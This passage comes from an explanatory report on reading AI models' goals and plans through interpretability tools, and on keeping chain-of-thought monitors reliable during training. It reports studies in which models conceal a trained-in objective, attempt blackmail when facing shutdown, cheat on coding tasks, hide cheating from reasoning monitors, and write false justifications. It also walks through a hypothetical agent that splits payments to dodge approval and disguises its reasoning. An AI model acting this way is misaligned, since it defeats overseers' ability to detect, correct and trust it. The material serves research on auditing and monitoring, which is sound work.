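The company's main measure of readability should be interpreted with care for the same reason. Guide Labs' announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B*, reports that over 84 per cent of the contribution to its predictions comes from the concept module. Under Madsen and colleagues' definition, this includes the unlabelled concepts, which greatly outnumber the labelled ones. If labelled concepts contributed 2.0 to a token's score of 5.0, unlabelled concepts 2.2 and the remainder 0.8, the module's share would be 84 per cent, but the labelled concepts' share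 would be only 40 per cent.

Madsen and colleagues also measured how well the model detected labelled concepts in new text, whether the labelled and unlabelled parts carried separate information, and whether each concept favoured related words. For the last test, another language model rated the match between the concept and the words from 1 to 5. All the measures improved as the company trained larger models with more computation.

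Adding the module seems to reduce performance only modestly. In experiments across a thousandfold range of training computation, it caused a small loss of efficiency that did not grow with scale. Steerling scored within about 10 per cent of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are the company's own results, and the comparison with other models cannot isolate the module's effect because the models also differ in their data and training methods.

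A contributor to the forum discussion *Steerling-8B* objected that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. This objection is too strong for the last step, where each concept's contribution to a token's score is exact and removing it changes the score, but it has more force for the earlier steps. The module shows that a "billing dispute" concept raised the score of the word "refund", but not how the earlier transformer layers activated that concept.

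### Modules with named operations

A *modular network* makes its intermediate steps visible by giving each one to a separate small network. In 2018, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory presented the Transparency by Design network (TbD-net), which answers questions about pictures of simple objects. The World Economic Forum's *This AI thinks like you to solve problems* describes how TbD-net handles the question "what color is the large metal cube?"

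1. A language component breaks the question into operations.
2. One module finds the large objects and highlights them on the picture.
3. The next keeps only those that are metal.
4. Another keeps only the cubes.
5. A final module reports the colour of what is left, which is red.

Each highlighted picture, called an attention mask, is the actual input to the next module. If the second mask includes a rubber ball, an observer can see that the "metal" module made the mistake.

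The researchers trained the network on 700,000 questions about 70,000 pictures and tested it on separate pictures. It answered 98.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. They then used the readable masks to find where it was going wrong, and the resulting changes raised its accuracy to 99.1 per cent, the best result on that test at the time.

The researchers judged readability by looking at the masks, which show what part of an image a module picks out but not why. A module labelled "metal" might respond to any shiny surface, and only a picture of shiny plastic would reveal the difference. The varying brightness of a mask could also carry unnamed information to the next module, as the invoice network's values did.

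The method is also hard to extend. Questions about coloured blocks need only a few operations, which the designers can list in advance, but nobody has such a list for writing software or negotiating a contract. Large mixture-of-experts language models do have separate modules, but developers use them mainly to save computation, and training determines what each module does. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) notes that the units inside these modules still respond to many unrelated things.

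### Transformers with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get readable parts without deciding in advance what the parts should be. In an ordinary transformer, each *neuron*, a unit that computes one number, takes input from thousands of others. A concept may be spread over many neurons, and one neuron may take part in many concepts. The researchers removed most of the connections to make it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

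Researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started by keeping all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models.

To test readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, or set of parts that could still do the task. They froze every other part at its average value and required the circuit to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

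The first circuit they explained closes a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 parts and 9 connections:

1. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark.
2. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the text, an attention step uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value.
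4. A positive value produces a double mark, and a negative value produces a single one.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages the number of opening brackets over all the tokens so far and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues expected this method to fail on long lists. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket over 10 tokens. When they tested long nested lists, the whole model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Because nobody had seen this failure before, their correct prediction is stronger evidence that they understood the circuit than a plausible diagram would be.

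Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as ordinary models of the same ability. They could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a researcher needed about a day to explain each circuit. They expect such models will probably never match the leading systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later review, lists the same limits on computation and size.

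### Small circuits that mislead

A small circuit may also differ from the one the model uses. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as OpenAI had found. Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, although the model had no reason to learn this rule. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed a circuit of about 10 parts.

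Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two people always had different genders in the sentences used for the search, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that performed well. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time, but many of these circuits almost always chose the wrong word, because they followed the second rule, which is readable but which the model was not relying on.

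Drori blames the search method and does not conclude that sparse training is unpromising. Drori's searches mostly set the unused parts of the network to zero. OpenAI instead froze them at their average values, which may give more faithful circuits. Still, a search that rewards circuits only for being small and performing well can produce a false explanation.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided choosing tasks. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. For a rule to count as good, this had to recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25 per cent. The rule also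 had to work on new text.

Korznikov and colleagues tested neurons in a different kind of sparse model. Each of its five layers has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active for any one token. A language model described what activated a neuron, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new excerpts.

| Measure | Sparse models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights with a reliable rule | 15% (Python code); 9.6% (stories) | 1.5% (stories); 0.4% (general text) |
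| Accuracy of neuron descriptions, where guessing gives 50% | 86.6% | 60.5% |

Sparsity clearly helps on both measures. But even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule, and the rules describe when a weight matters rather than what it contributes. Korznikov's model writes only short children's stories. Its designers estimate that cutting the active neurons from 64 to eight requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same performance. If this held for large models, the overhead would be far lower than OpenAI's.

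Making only part of an existing model sparse is a compromise that takes less compute. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained a model with seven billion weights to use less than 0.5 per cent of its original attention connections between tokens, while its prediction loss rose only from 2.24 to 2.29. Some circuits then had up to 100 times fewer connections. This makes it easier to trace where information travels, but the neurons that process it are as hard to interpret as before.

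### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers often accept opaque models for no benefit. An explanation added to an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead. She also argued that readable models are not necessarily less accurate.

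Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret. A one-sentence rule was about as accurate on data from Florida. It predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin argues more generally that when many different models fit the data about equally well, some of them are probably simple.

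Critics usually reply that this works for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age and number of offences. A language model starts with tokens and an image network with pixels, so most of their task is to form useful concepts. One critic pointed to an experiment in which researchers trained networks to be easy to approximate with small decision trees. On the hardest task, speech recognition, the network scored about 0.95 and the tree about 0.75, where guessing would score 0.5. The critic added that there can be many accurate models without a readable one among them, just as there can be many professional basketball players without a short one.

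The newer results support part of each position. TbD-net and Steerling show that networks can gain some readable structure with little sacrifice, even for images and text. But most of Steerling's computation remains opaque, and when OpenAI tried to make every connection traceable, the network needed at least a hundred times as much compute. Rudin's case is strong for the invoice network and much weaker for a general agent.

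### Penalising opacity

In 2020 the AI alignment researcher Daniel Filan proposed making readability part of what training rewards. Developers would choose a mathematical measure of opacity and add it to the ordinary loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × opacity

The number λ sets how much performance the developers will give up for a more readable network. Filan wanted them to be able to check before release whether a system could cause human extinction and whether it might try. He preferred simple measures that do not depend on another opaque network. He expected the loss of performance to be small, since networks often perform well under constraints.

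Draye's method is close to this proposal because it minimises the number of attention connections while holding the task loss below a limit. Its weakness is that training lowers whatever developers measure, and a network can have few connections or few active neurons without being understandable. Korznikov and colleagues mention an earlier design that reduced neuron activity but may have hidden the neurons' mixed meanings instead of removing them.

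Filan's critics doubted that people could keep up with the work of understanding the trained network. They argued that even if a network divided neatly into modules, and the effort of understanding it grew only in proportion to its size, a system people understood might cost 100 times as much as an opaque one. Filan agreed that the task was difficult but thought too few people had tried it to know how difficult.

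Another group of researchers proposes starting with a small system whose architecture people definitely understand. They would enlarge it slightly and use its data, objective and training time to predict what it will learn and how quickly. If the prediction failed, they would improve their theory before enlarging the system again, and they would take smaller steps as it approached human abilities. This is a stricter test than explaining a finished network, because a researcher can always invent an explanation for what has already happened. Madsen and colleagues predicted Steerling's loss fairly accurately from smaller models, but loss measures how well a model performs rather than what it has learned. The researchers who proposed building up from small systems have not shown that their method works for a capable system.

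### From readable parts to a readable goal

The invoice network comes close to having a readable motive. It makes one kind of decision, and its three weights show everything the second stage responds to. TbD-net has no aims of its own to read, since each question determines what it looks for.

Suppose two agents handle invoices for months, and training has left one steering toward catching fraud and the other toward avoiding complaints from suppliers. Both would need concepts for new suppliers, unusual amounts and likely complaints, because even the fraud-catching agent has to answer angry letters. An observer could see the "likely complaint" concept become active in both agents without learning which one was trying to avoid complaints. The difference would appear when a fraudulent supplier threatened to complain and only the complaint-avoiding agent paid. To find it earlier, engineers could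 keep the evidence of fraud fixed, change the value of the "likely complaint" concept and see whether each agent's decision changed.

Concept labels can also describe the text instead of the model. Guide Labs' labels come from documents, so a concept for deception could be active when Steerling is writing a story about a swindler, even if it isn't trying to deceive the reader.

Filan therefore argued that transparency research needs a theory of agents. Researchers would need definitions of a belief, a preference and an agent that they could check against a network's structure before running the network. He acknowledged that nobody had produced satisfactory definitions. But he thought planning was much more likely than image recognition to use crisp algorithms that people could write down. If so, the parts of a network that pursue goals might be easier to read than the parts that recognize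 images.

The sparse-transformer experiments have not tested this, because closing quotation marks and counting brackets require no lasting goal. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to reproduce a larger model's behaviour on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception or goal-seeking. This would avoid having to make the whole system sparse, but the sparse copy would have to match both the larger model's answers and the part of that model that sets its goals.

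## Reading goals and plans from a network's internal state

Leading AI models are not built from parts with readable meanings, so anyone who wants to read their plans has to extract them from the activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes. For an AI agent that handles invoices, an ideal instrument would translate those numbers into a plan such as "split this payment into three, so that none of them needs approval".

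The instrument would have to find the plan before the agent acted on it and identify the goal behind it. Researchers would also have to show that changing what the instrument reads changes the agent's behaviour, because networks contain a lot of information they do not use. The invoice agent's activations might reveal the day of the week, since every invoice has a date, even if the day has no effect on what the agent pays.

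### Hidden plans in a puzzle game

Some of the clearest evidence that networks form plans internally comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. Its designers gave it no planner and no model of the game's rules. It runs its three layers three times before each move.

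The researchers guessed that if the network planned, it would store the direction, if any, in which it would next push a box off each square, and similarly the direction from which the player would next step onto each square. For box pushes, the possible answers were up, down, left, right or never. They tested this with *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input. For each possible answer *k*, a probe computes a score sₖ = wₖ · g, where g is the list of 32 numbers that a layer stores for one square and wₖ is a list of learned weights. With five possible answers, a probe has only 160 weights, so it is unlikely to be solving the puzzle by itself.

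The probes predicted the network's later moves far better than similar probes given only the board. Their readings across all the squares formed routes that linked boxes to targets, though some routes had gaps. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network stand still for five turns, the probes' predictions improved over the 15 extra rounds of computation. A monitor could therefore have read much of the plan before the first move.

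The researchers then tried to change the plan. They designed levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally took the short one. At squares on the short route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations, g′ = g + wₖ. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that led along it. They counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with weights from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. They used 200 levels for the player's route and 200 for a box's route.

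| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes' results varied widely, but the trained probes did better on average in every case. In snapshots from training, the network began to benefit from extra thinking time only once the probes could read its plans well.

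This is good evidence that the network forms a plan before acting and that the plan influences its actions, but the researchers had unusual advantages. They knew what a Sokoban plan would consist of, and the network's design stored information about each square in a matching position. They also did not have to identify an unknown goal, since the targets were marked on the board. An invoice agent has no board, and nobody has a complete list of the steps its plans could contain. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and a second game, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

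### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models also form plans internally, at least over short distances. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They broke its activations down into *features*, components each active for a particular kind of content, such as one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". Inserting "green" instead led it to write a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

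In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that a planned rhyme also affects the words before it. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 planned "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the internal representation of "fight" with that of "light", the line ended in "morning light". Merely making the word "light" more likely would not explain why "coming" changed to "morning".

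These plans cover a single line of verse. Finding them does not show that a monitor could find a plan to steal money over three months, which an agent would have to keep or rebuild over many thousands of forward passes.

### The search for a trained-in objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover a model's motive in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford research paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all *reward models*, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. It also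 began to act on the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models as well as 47 separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had trained it to do. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. The successful teams combined conversations with the model, searches of its training data and *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break activations down into features.

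It is hard to tell how much of this success came from reading the model's activations, because the training data contained invented documents describing the biases. Bricken and colleagues later gave the task to an AI auditor. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditor could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out those documents. Sparse autoencoders may therefore have worked partly by helping to find incriminating text in the training data. If a model developed a harmful aim by accident, there might be no such text to find.

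### Translating activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, developed a tool that does not need labelled examples of what activations mean. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two networks made from copies of the model under study, and works as follows:

1. Researchers record an activation h, the list of numbers at one layer for one token.
2. The first network, the *verbaliser*, receives h in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
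3. The second network, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and produces its own list of numbers, ĥ.
4. The training program measures the error ‖h − ĥ‖², the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small errors.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

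FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always produced the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. When the researchers started with plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so they first trained both networks on another Claude model's summaries of ordinary text. This raised the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the descriptions kept the summaries' style through later training. To check for hidden codes, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was apparently using the ordinary meaning of the text.

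Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and test the effect on the model. For the "grab it" couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation. They then turned the original and edited descriptions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were garbled.

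In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the developer's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward rather than just promoting a particular answer. However, the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

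NLAs have also helped explain real faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions showed that it was representing the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

The strongest result on motives came from the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. An AI auditor with an NLA could find the model's hidden objective without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the auditor provoked an odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then found NLA descriptions of it as a known reward-model bias. The NLA's training data did not include the invented documents, but the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already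 contained what those documents had taught. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could in principle describe things that are not in the activation, and this one had the knowledge to do so.

The choice of layer also affected the result. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network described the general aim, while one for a layer two-thirds of the way through described only particular biases. An auditor who chose the later layer might have seen the biases without learning what connected them.

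### False statements in the descriptions

NLAs often invent details. For a text about Korean royal records, one named a source that the text did not mention. Statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for repeated themes. But they could check only statements about the text, since nobody has an independent record of a model's aims, so false statements about motives would be harder to catch.

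One way around this is to change the situation and see whether the descriptions change as expected. The researchers did this for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. They sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and flagged the response if the description of any of those tokens mentioned a test. They flagged only 2 of 50 real coding sessions, and both were about designing tests. On 10 of 16 tests, they flagged more than 5 per cent of responses, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the test questions more realistic tended to lower the rate. In one test, however, the NLA detected less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, partly because 50 tokens covered so little of a long response.

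*How robust are natural language autoencoders* raises a more basic doubt about the method. The researchers first trained a verbaliser to make implausible statements, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. After the usual training, this NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were still implausible. In NLAs that started with plausible descriptions, the share of plausible statements fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during training. The researchers don't call the implausible statements false, because a strange description could conceivably reflect something in the network's computation. They also don't know whether the result holds at larger scale. Anthropic's descriptions did become somewhat more informative during training, on tests with known answers. But a high reconstruction score is weak evidence that a description is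 true, much weaker than the experiments in which researchers edited a description and predicted the effect.

The method also requires a lot of computation. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so even for a single conversation it becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. It is better suited to investigating a particular moment than to monitoring an agent all day.

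### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues developed the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which takes less compute and gives a ranked list of words instead of a description. These are the words that an activation generally makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later.

To build the lens, the researchers measure how a tiny change to each number in a middle layer would affect each number in the last layer, at the same token and at later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian. The effects depend partly on what the text is about, so the researchers average them over 1,000 texts. If J is the averaged table for a layer and h is an activation there, the readout is approximately softmax(W J h), where W is the table the model uses to turn the last layer's numbers into token scores.

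When a model is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens finds "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions with an unstated middle step, the same kind of swap produced the expected answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

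The *J-space* is the part of a model's activations that a few of these word representations, usually 25 at most, can account for. It never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations, but it seems to have a disproportionate effect on reasoning. In a test with 90 questions, the researchers split the representation of each intermediate step into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part. The second figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers kept the relevant J-space contents fixed.

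Gurnee and colleagues then used the lens on a test in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the readout included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the representations of words like "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model still refused in most runs, usually on ethical grounds, but its original behaviour alone would not have revealed the risk.

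The lens also showed traces of the objective in the model that Marks and colleagues trained. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective. This is a useful warning sign, but the two words do not show whether the model aims to exploit biases or to avoid them, and the researchers knew which words to look for.

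Another model learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it began to answer ordinary coding requests, its readout contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick". These words had already appeared after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning on the tasks, so they may partly reflect its training documents rather than what it was going to do.

### What the lens misses

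The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the list it produces does not show how those concepts relate. A list containing "executive", "threat" and "shutdown" could mean that the executive threatens the model or that the model threatens the executive. Some readouts make no sense to people, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

Some information also affects behaviour without passing through the J-space. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it was using the passage's language in a way the swap did not affect. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that routine tasks can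 bypass the J-space, and they warn that a sufficiently practised harmful behaviour might do the same. This is a serious problem for reading motives, because a tendency that training has reinforced in thousands of tasks may have become routine.

When auditors know which behaviour they are looking for, a probe trained to detect it may be more practical than either tool. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov tested this in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), using models with one billion weights, some of which reasoned in text and others in activations alone. The task was to detect when a hint in the question had changed the model's answer. Probes that read the activations at the answer were the most consistently accurate monitors for both kinds of model. This suggests that some monitoring could still work if models stopped reasoning in text. But the probes had to be trained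 on labelled examples, which are easy to make for hints and very hard to make for a motive nobody has seen. On question answering, the results also got worse when the questions came from a different dataset.

### Is there a single goal to read?

All these tools would be more useful if a network had one compact goal in its activations. Researchers disagree about whether to expect this.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how training could produce a network that searches through possible actions and scores them against a compact, explicitly represented objective. Training might favour such a network because one search procedure and one objective can take up less space than a separate rule for every situation, and can work in situations that training did not include. The network would have something like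 the hospital robot's goal entry, except that nobody wrote it or knows where it is.

In *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner argue that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it in a given situation, so a learner ends up with many tendencies, each active in certain contexts. They call these tendencies *shards*. Their essay is about people, but supporters of the theory expect AI systems trained by reinforcement learning to develop similarly.

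The two views predict different results from a reliable instrument:

| Test | One compact goal | Many context-dependent tendencies |
|---|---|---|
| Read the network during unrelated tasks | The same objective each time | Different influences, sometimes in conflict |
| Replace one goal representation | Plans change in every task | Behaviour changes only where that tendency is active |
| Put the network in a new situation | The known goal predicts its choice | The choice depends on which tendencies the situation activates |

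A network studied by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) fits the second view better. It learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right, depending on the maze. They found 11 sets of activations that tracked the cheese's location, but editing these only partly controlled where the network went.

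The Sokoban network gives some support to the first view because it appears to search for routes and improve them. But Bush and colleagues did not look for a separate representation of its objective, and the network may not have one that engineers could replace.

The evidence from language models is mixed. Marks and colleagues' model acted on biases that training had not rewarded, and "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space on every kind of question the researchers tried, as one would expect from a compact goal. However, its training documents had stated the idea behind that goal, so the model shows that a network can acquire a general aim when developers supply one, not that ordinary training tends to produce one. In the model that learned to cheat, the suspicious words appeared on programming tasks but not on other requests, which looks more like a context-specific tendency.

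An auditor could learn more from one good reading if the agent has a compact goal than if it has many separate tendencies. Suppose she is checking whether an invoice agent will pay a fraudulent supplier who threatens to complain. If the agent has a compact goal of avoiding complaints, she could detect that goal while the agent handles a routine bill, and predict that it would pay. If it has many separate tendencies, the relevant one might be inactive until a supplier makes a threat, so she would have to think of that situation and test it.

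## Training the system without spoiling the readout

An instrument that reads a network correctly may become wrong after further training. The risk is greatest when the training score depends on the readout.

Suppose the invoice agent needs a manager's approval for any payment above £10,000, and training rewards it for paying quickly. It begins to split large payments into smaller ones, and writes in its chain of thought that this avoids approval. The developers notice, and have a monitor subtract 0.5 from the reward whenever the reasoning mentions avoiding approval.

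| What the agent does | Task score | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the manager | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Splits the payment and writes why | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Splits the payment and calls it routine | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Suppose that when the penalty begins, the agent splits payments openly in 90 of 100 attempts, asks the manager in nine, and disguises the splitting with harmless wording in one. The average reward is about 0.52. Asking the manager and disguised splitting both earn more than that, so both become more common, but disguised splitting earns the most and grows fastest. With enough training, the agent will split nearly every large payment while the monitor finds nothing wrong.

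A penalty based on the network's activations has the same flaw. If developers penalise a probe's score, the training program can calculate how each activation affects that score. It can then shift the activations until the score is zero, even if the rest of the network still uses the information in another form.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised bad reasoning text in 2025, and their model learned to hide its intent while still cheating. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a similar model to study how to repair it. They trained a small open model to write short programs that passed visible tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. Hidden tests showed whether the programs really worked. The researchers selected a version that hid its cheating well. In that version, 86.3 per cent of the answers were cheats, and the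 monitor caught 1.4 per cent of those. Because of this selection, the figures show how bad the damage can get rather than how often it happens.

### Training on the answer alone

Developers can avoid training on the reasoning by scoring only the final answer, but Drori and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the reasoning can still become less informative. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* calls this *spillover* and considers it plausible that it harms monitoring more than small amounts of accidental training on the reasoning do.

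Training a model's answers could also change its reasoning in two ways. First, the same weights produce both, so a model trained to sound confident and harmless in its answers may start to sound that way in its reasoning. Second, reinforcement learning usually credits a reward to the whole attempt, including the reasoning. If the invoice agent tends to write a reassuring report after reassuring reasoning, rewarding the report also makes that kind of reasoning more likely, even though no grader read it.

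Rewarding wrong answers can have a similar effect. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave models hints pointing to wrong answers and rewarded them for choosing those answers. The models often wrote false arguments for their choices instead of writing that they had followed the hints.

Efforts to save money can also make chains of thought less informative. Long chains are expensive, so some developers reward shorter ones. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. Another language model then rated each chain from 0 to 4 for how much of the necessary reasoning it contained and how easily a person could follow it. On a set of hard science questions, the combined score fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 training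 steps and to 3.480 after 200. The drop was smaller on a broader test of knowledge, from 3.958 to 3.872. Although nobody had asked the model to conceal anything, the penalty led it to drop text it could do without, including some that was useful to a reader.

### Keeping graders from seeing the reasoning

Large developers use *graders*, language models that read another model's work and score it for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives guidelines for this stage and argues that companies should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A live monitor may still look for misaligned actions and pause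 a run automatically. Pausing doesn't reward the model for better wording, so it creates much less pressure to conceal than a penalty would.

Under this rule, training will sometimes reward lucky guesses and well-hidden cheats, because a grader that sees only the answer cannot distinguish them from sound solutions. Developers also have to leave troubling reasoning uncorrected, because correcting it would destroy evidence of the system's motives and plans.

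Companies have found the rule hard to follow. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training its model Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, smaller error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6 near the end of its training, and a miscommunication had exposed reasoning from the earlier Opus 4.

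OpenAI built a program to scan its past training runs and found cases of its own. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that saw the reasoning scored 1.5 per cent of the *trajectories*, or recorded attempts at a task. The company concluded that the damage was probably small. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that model's monitorability score.

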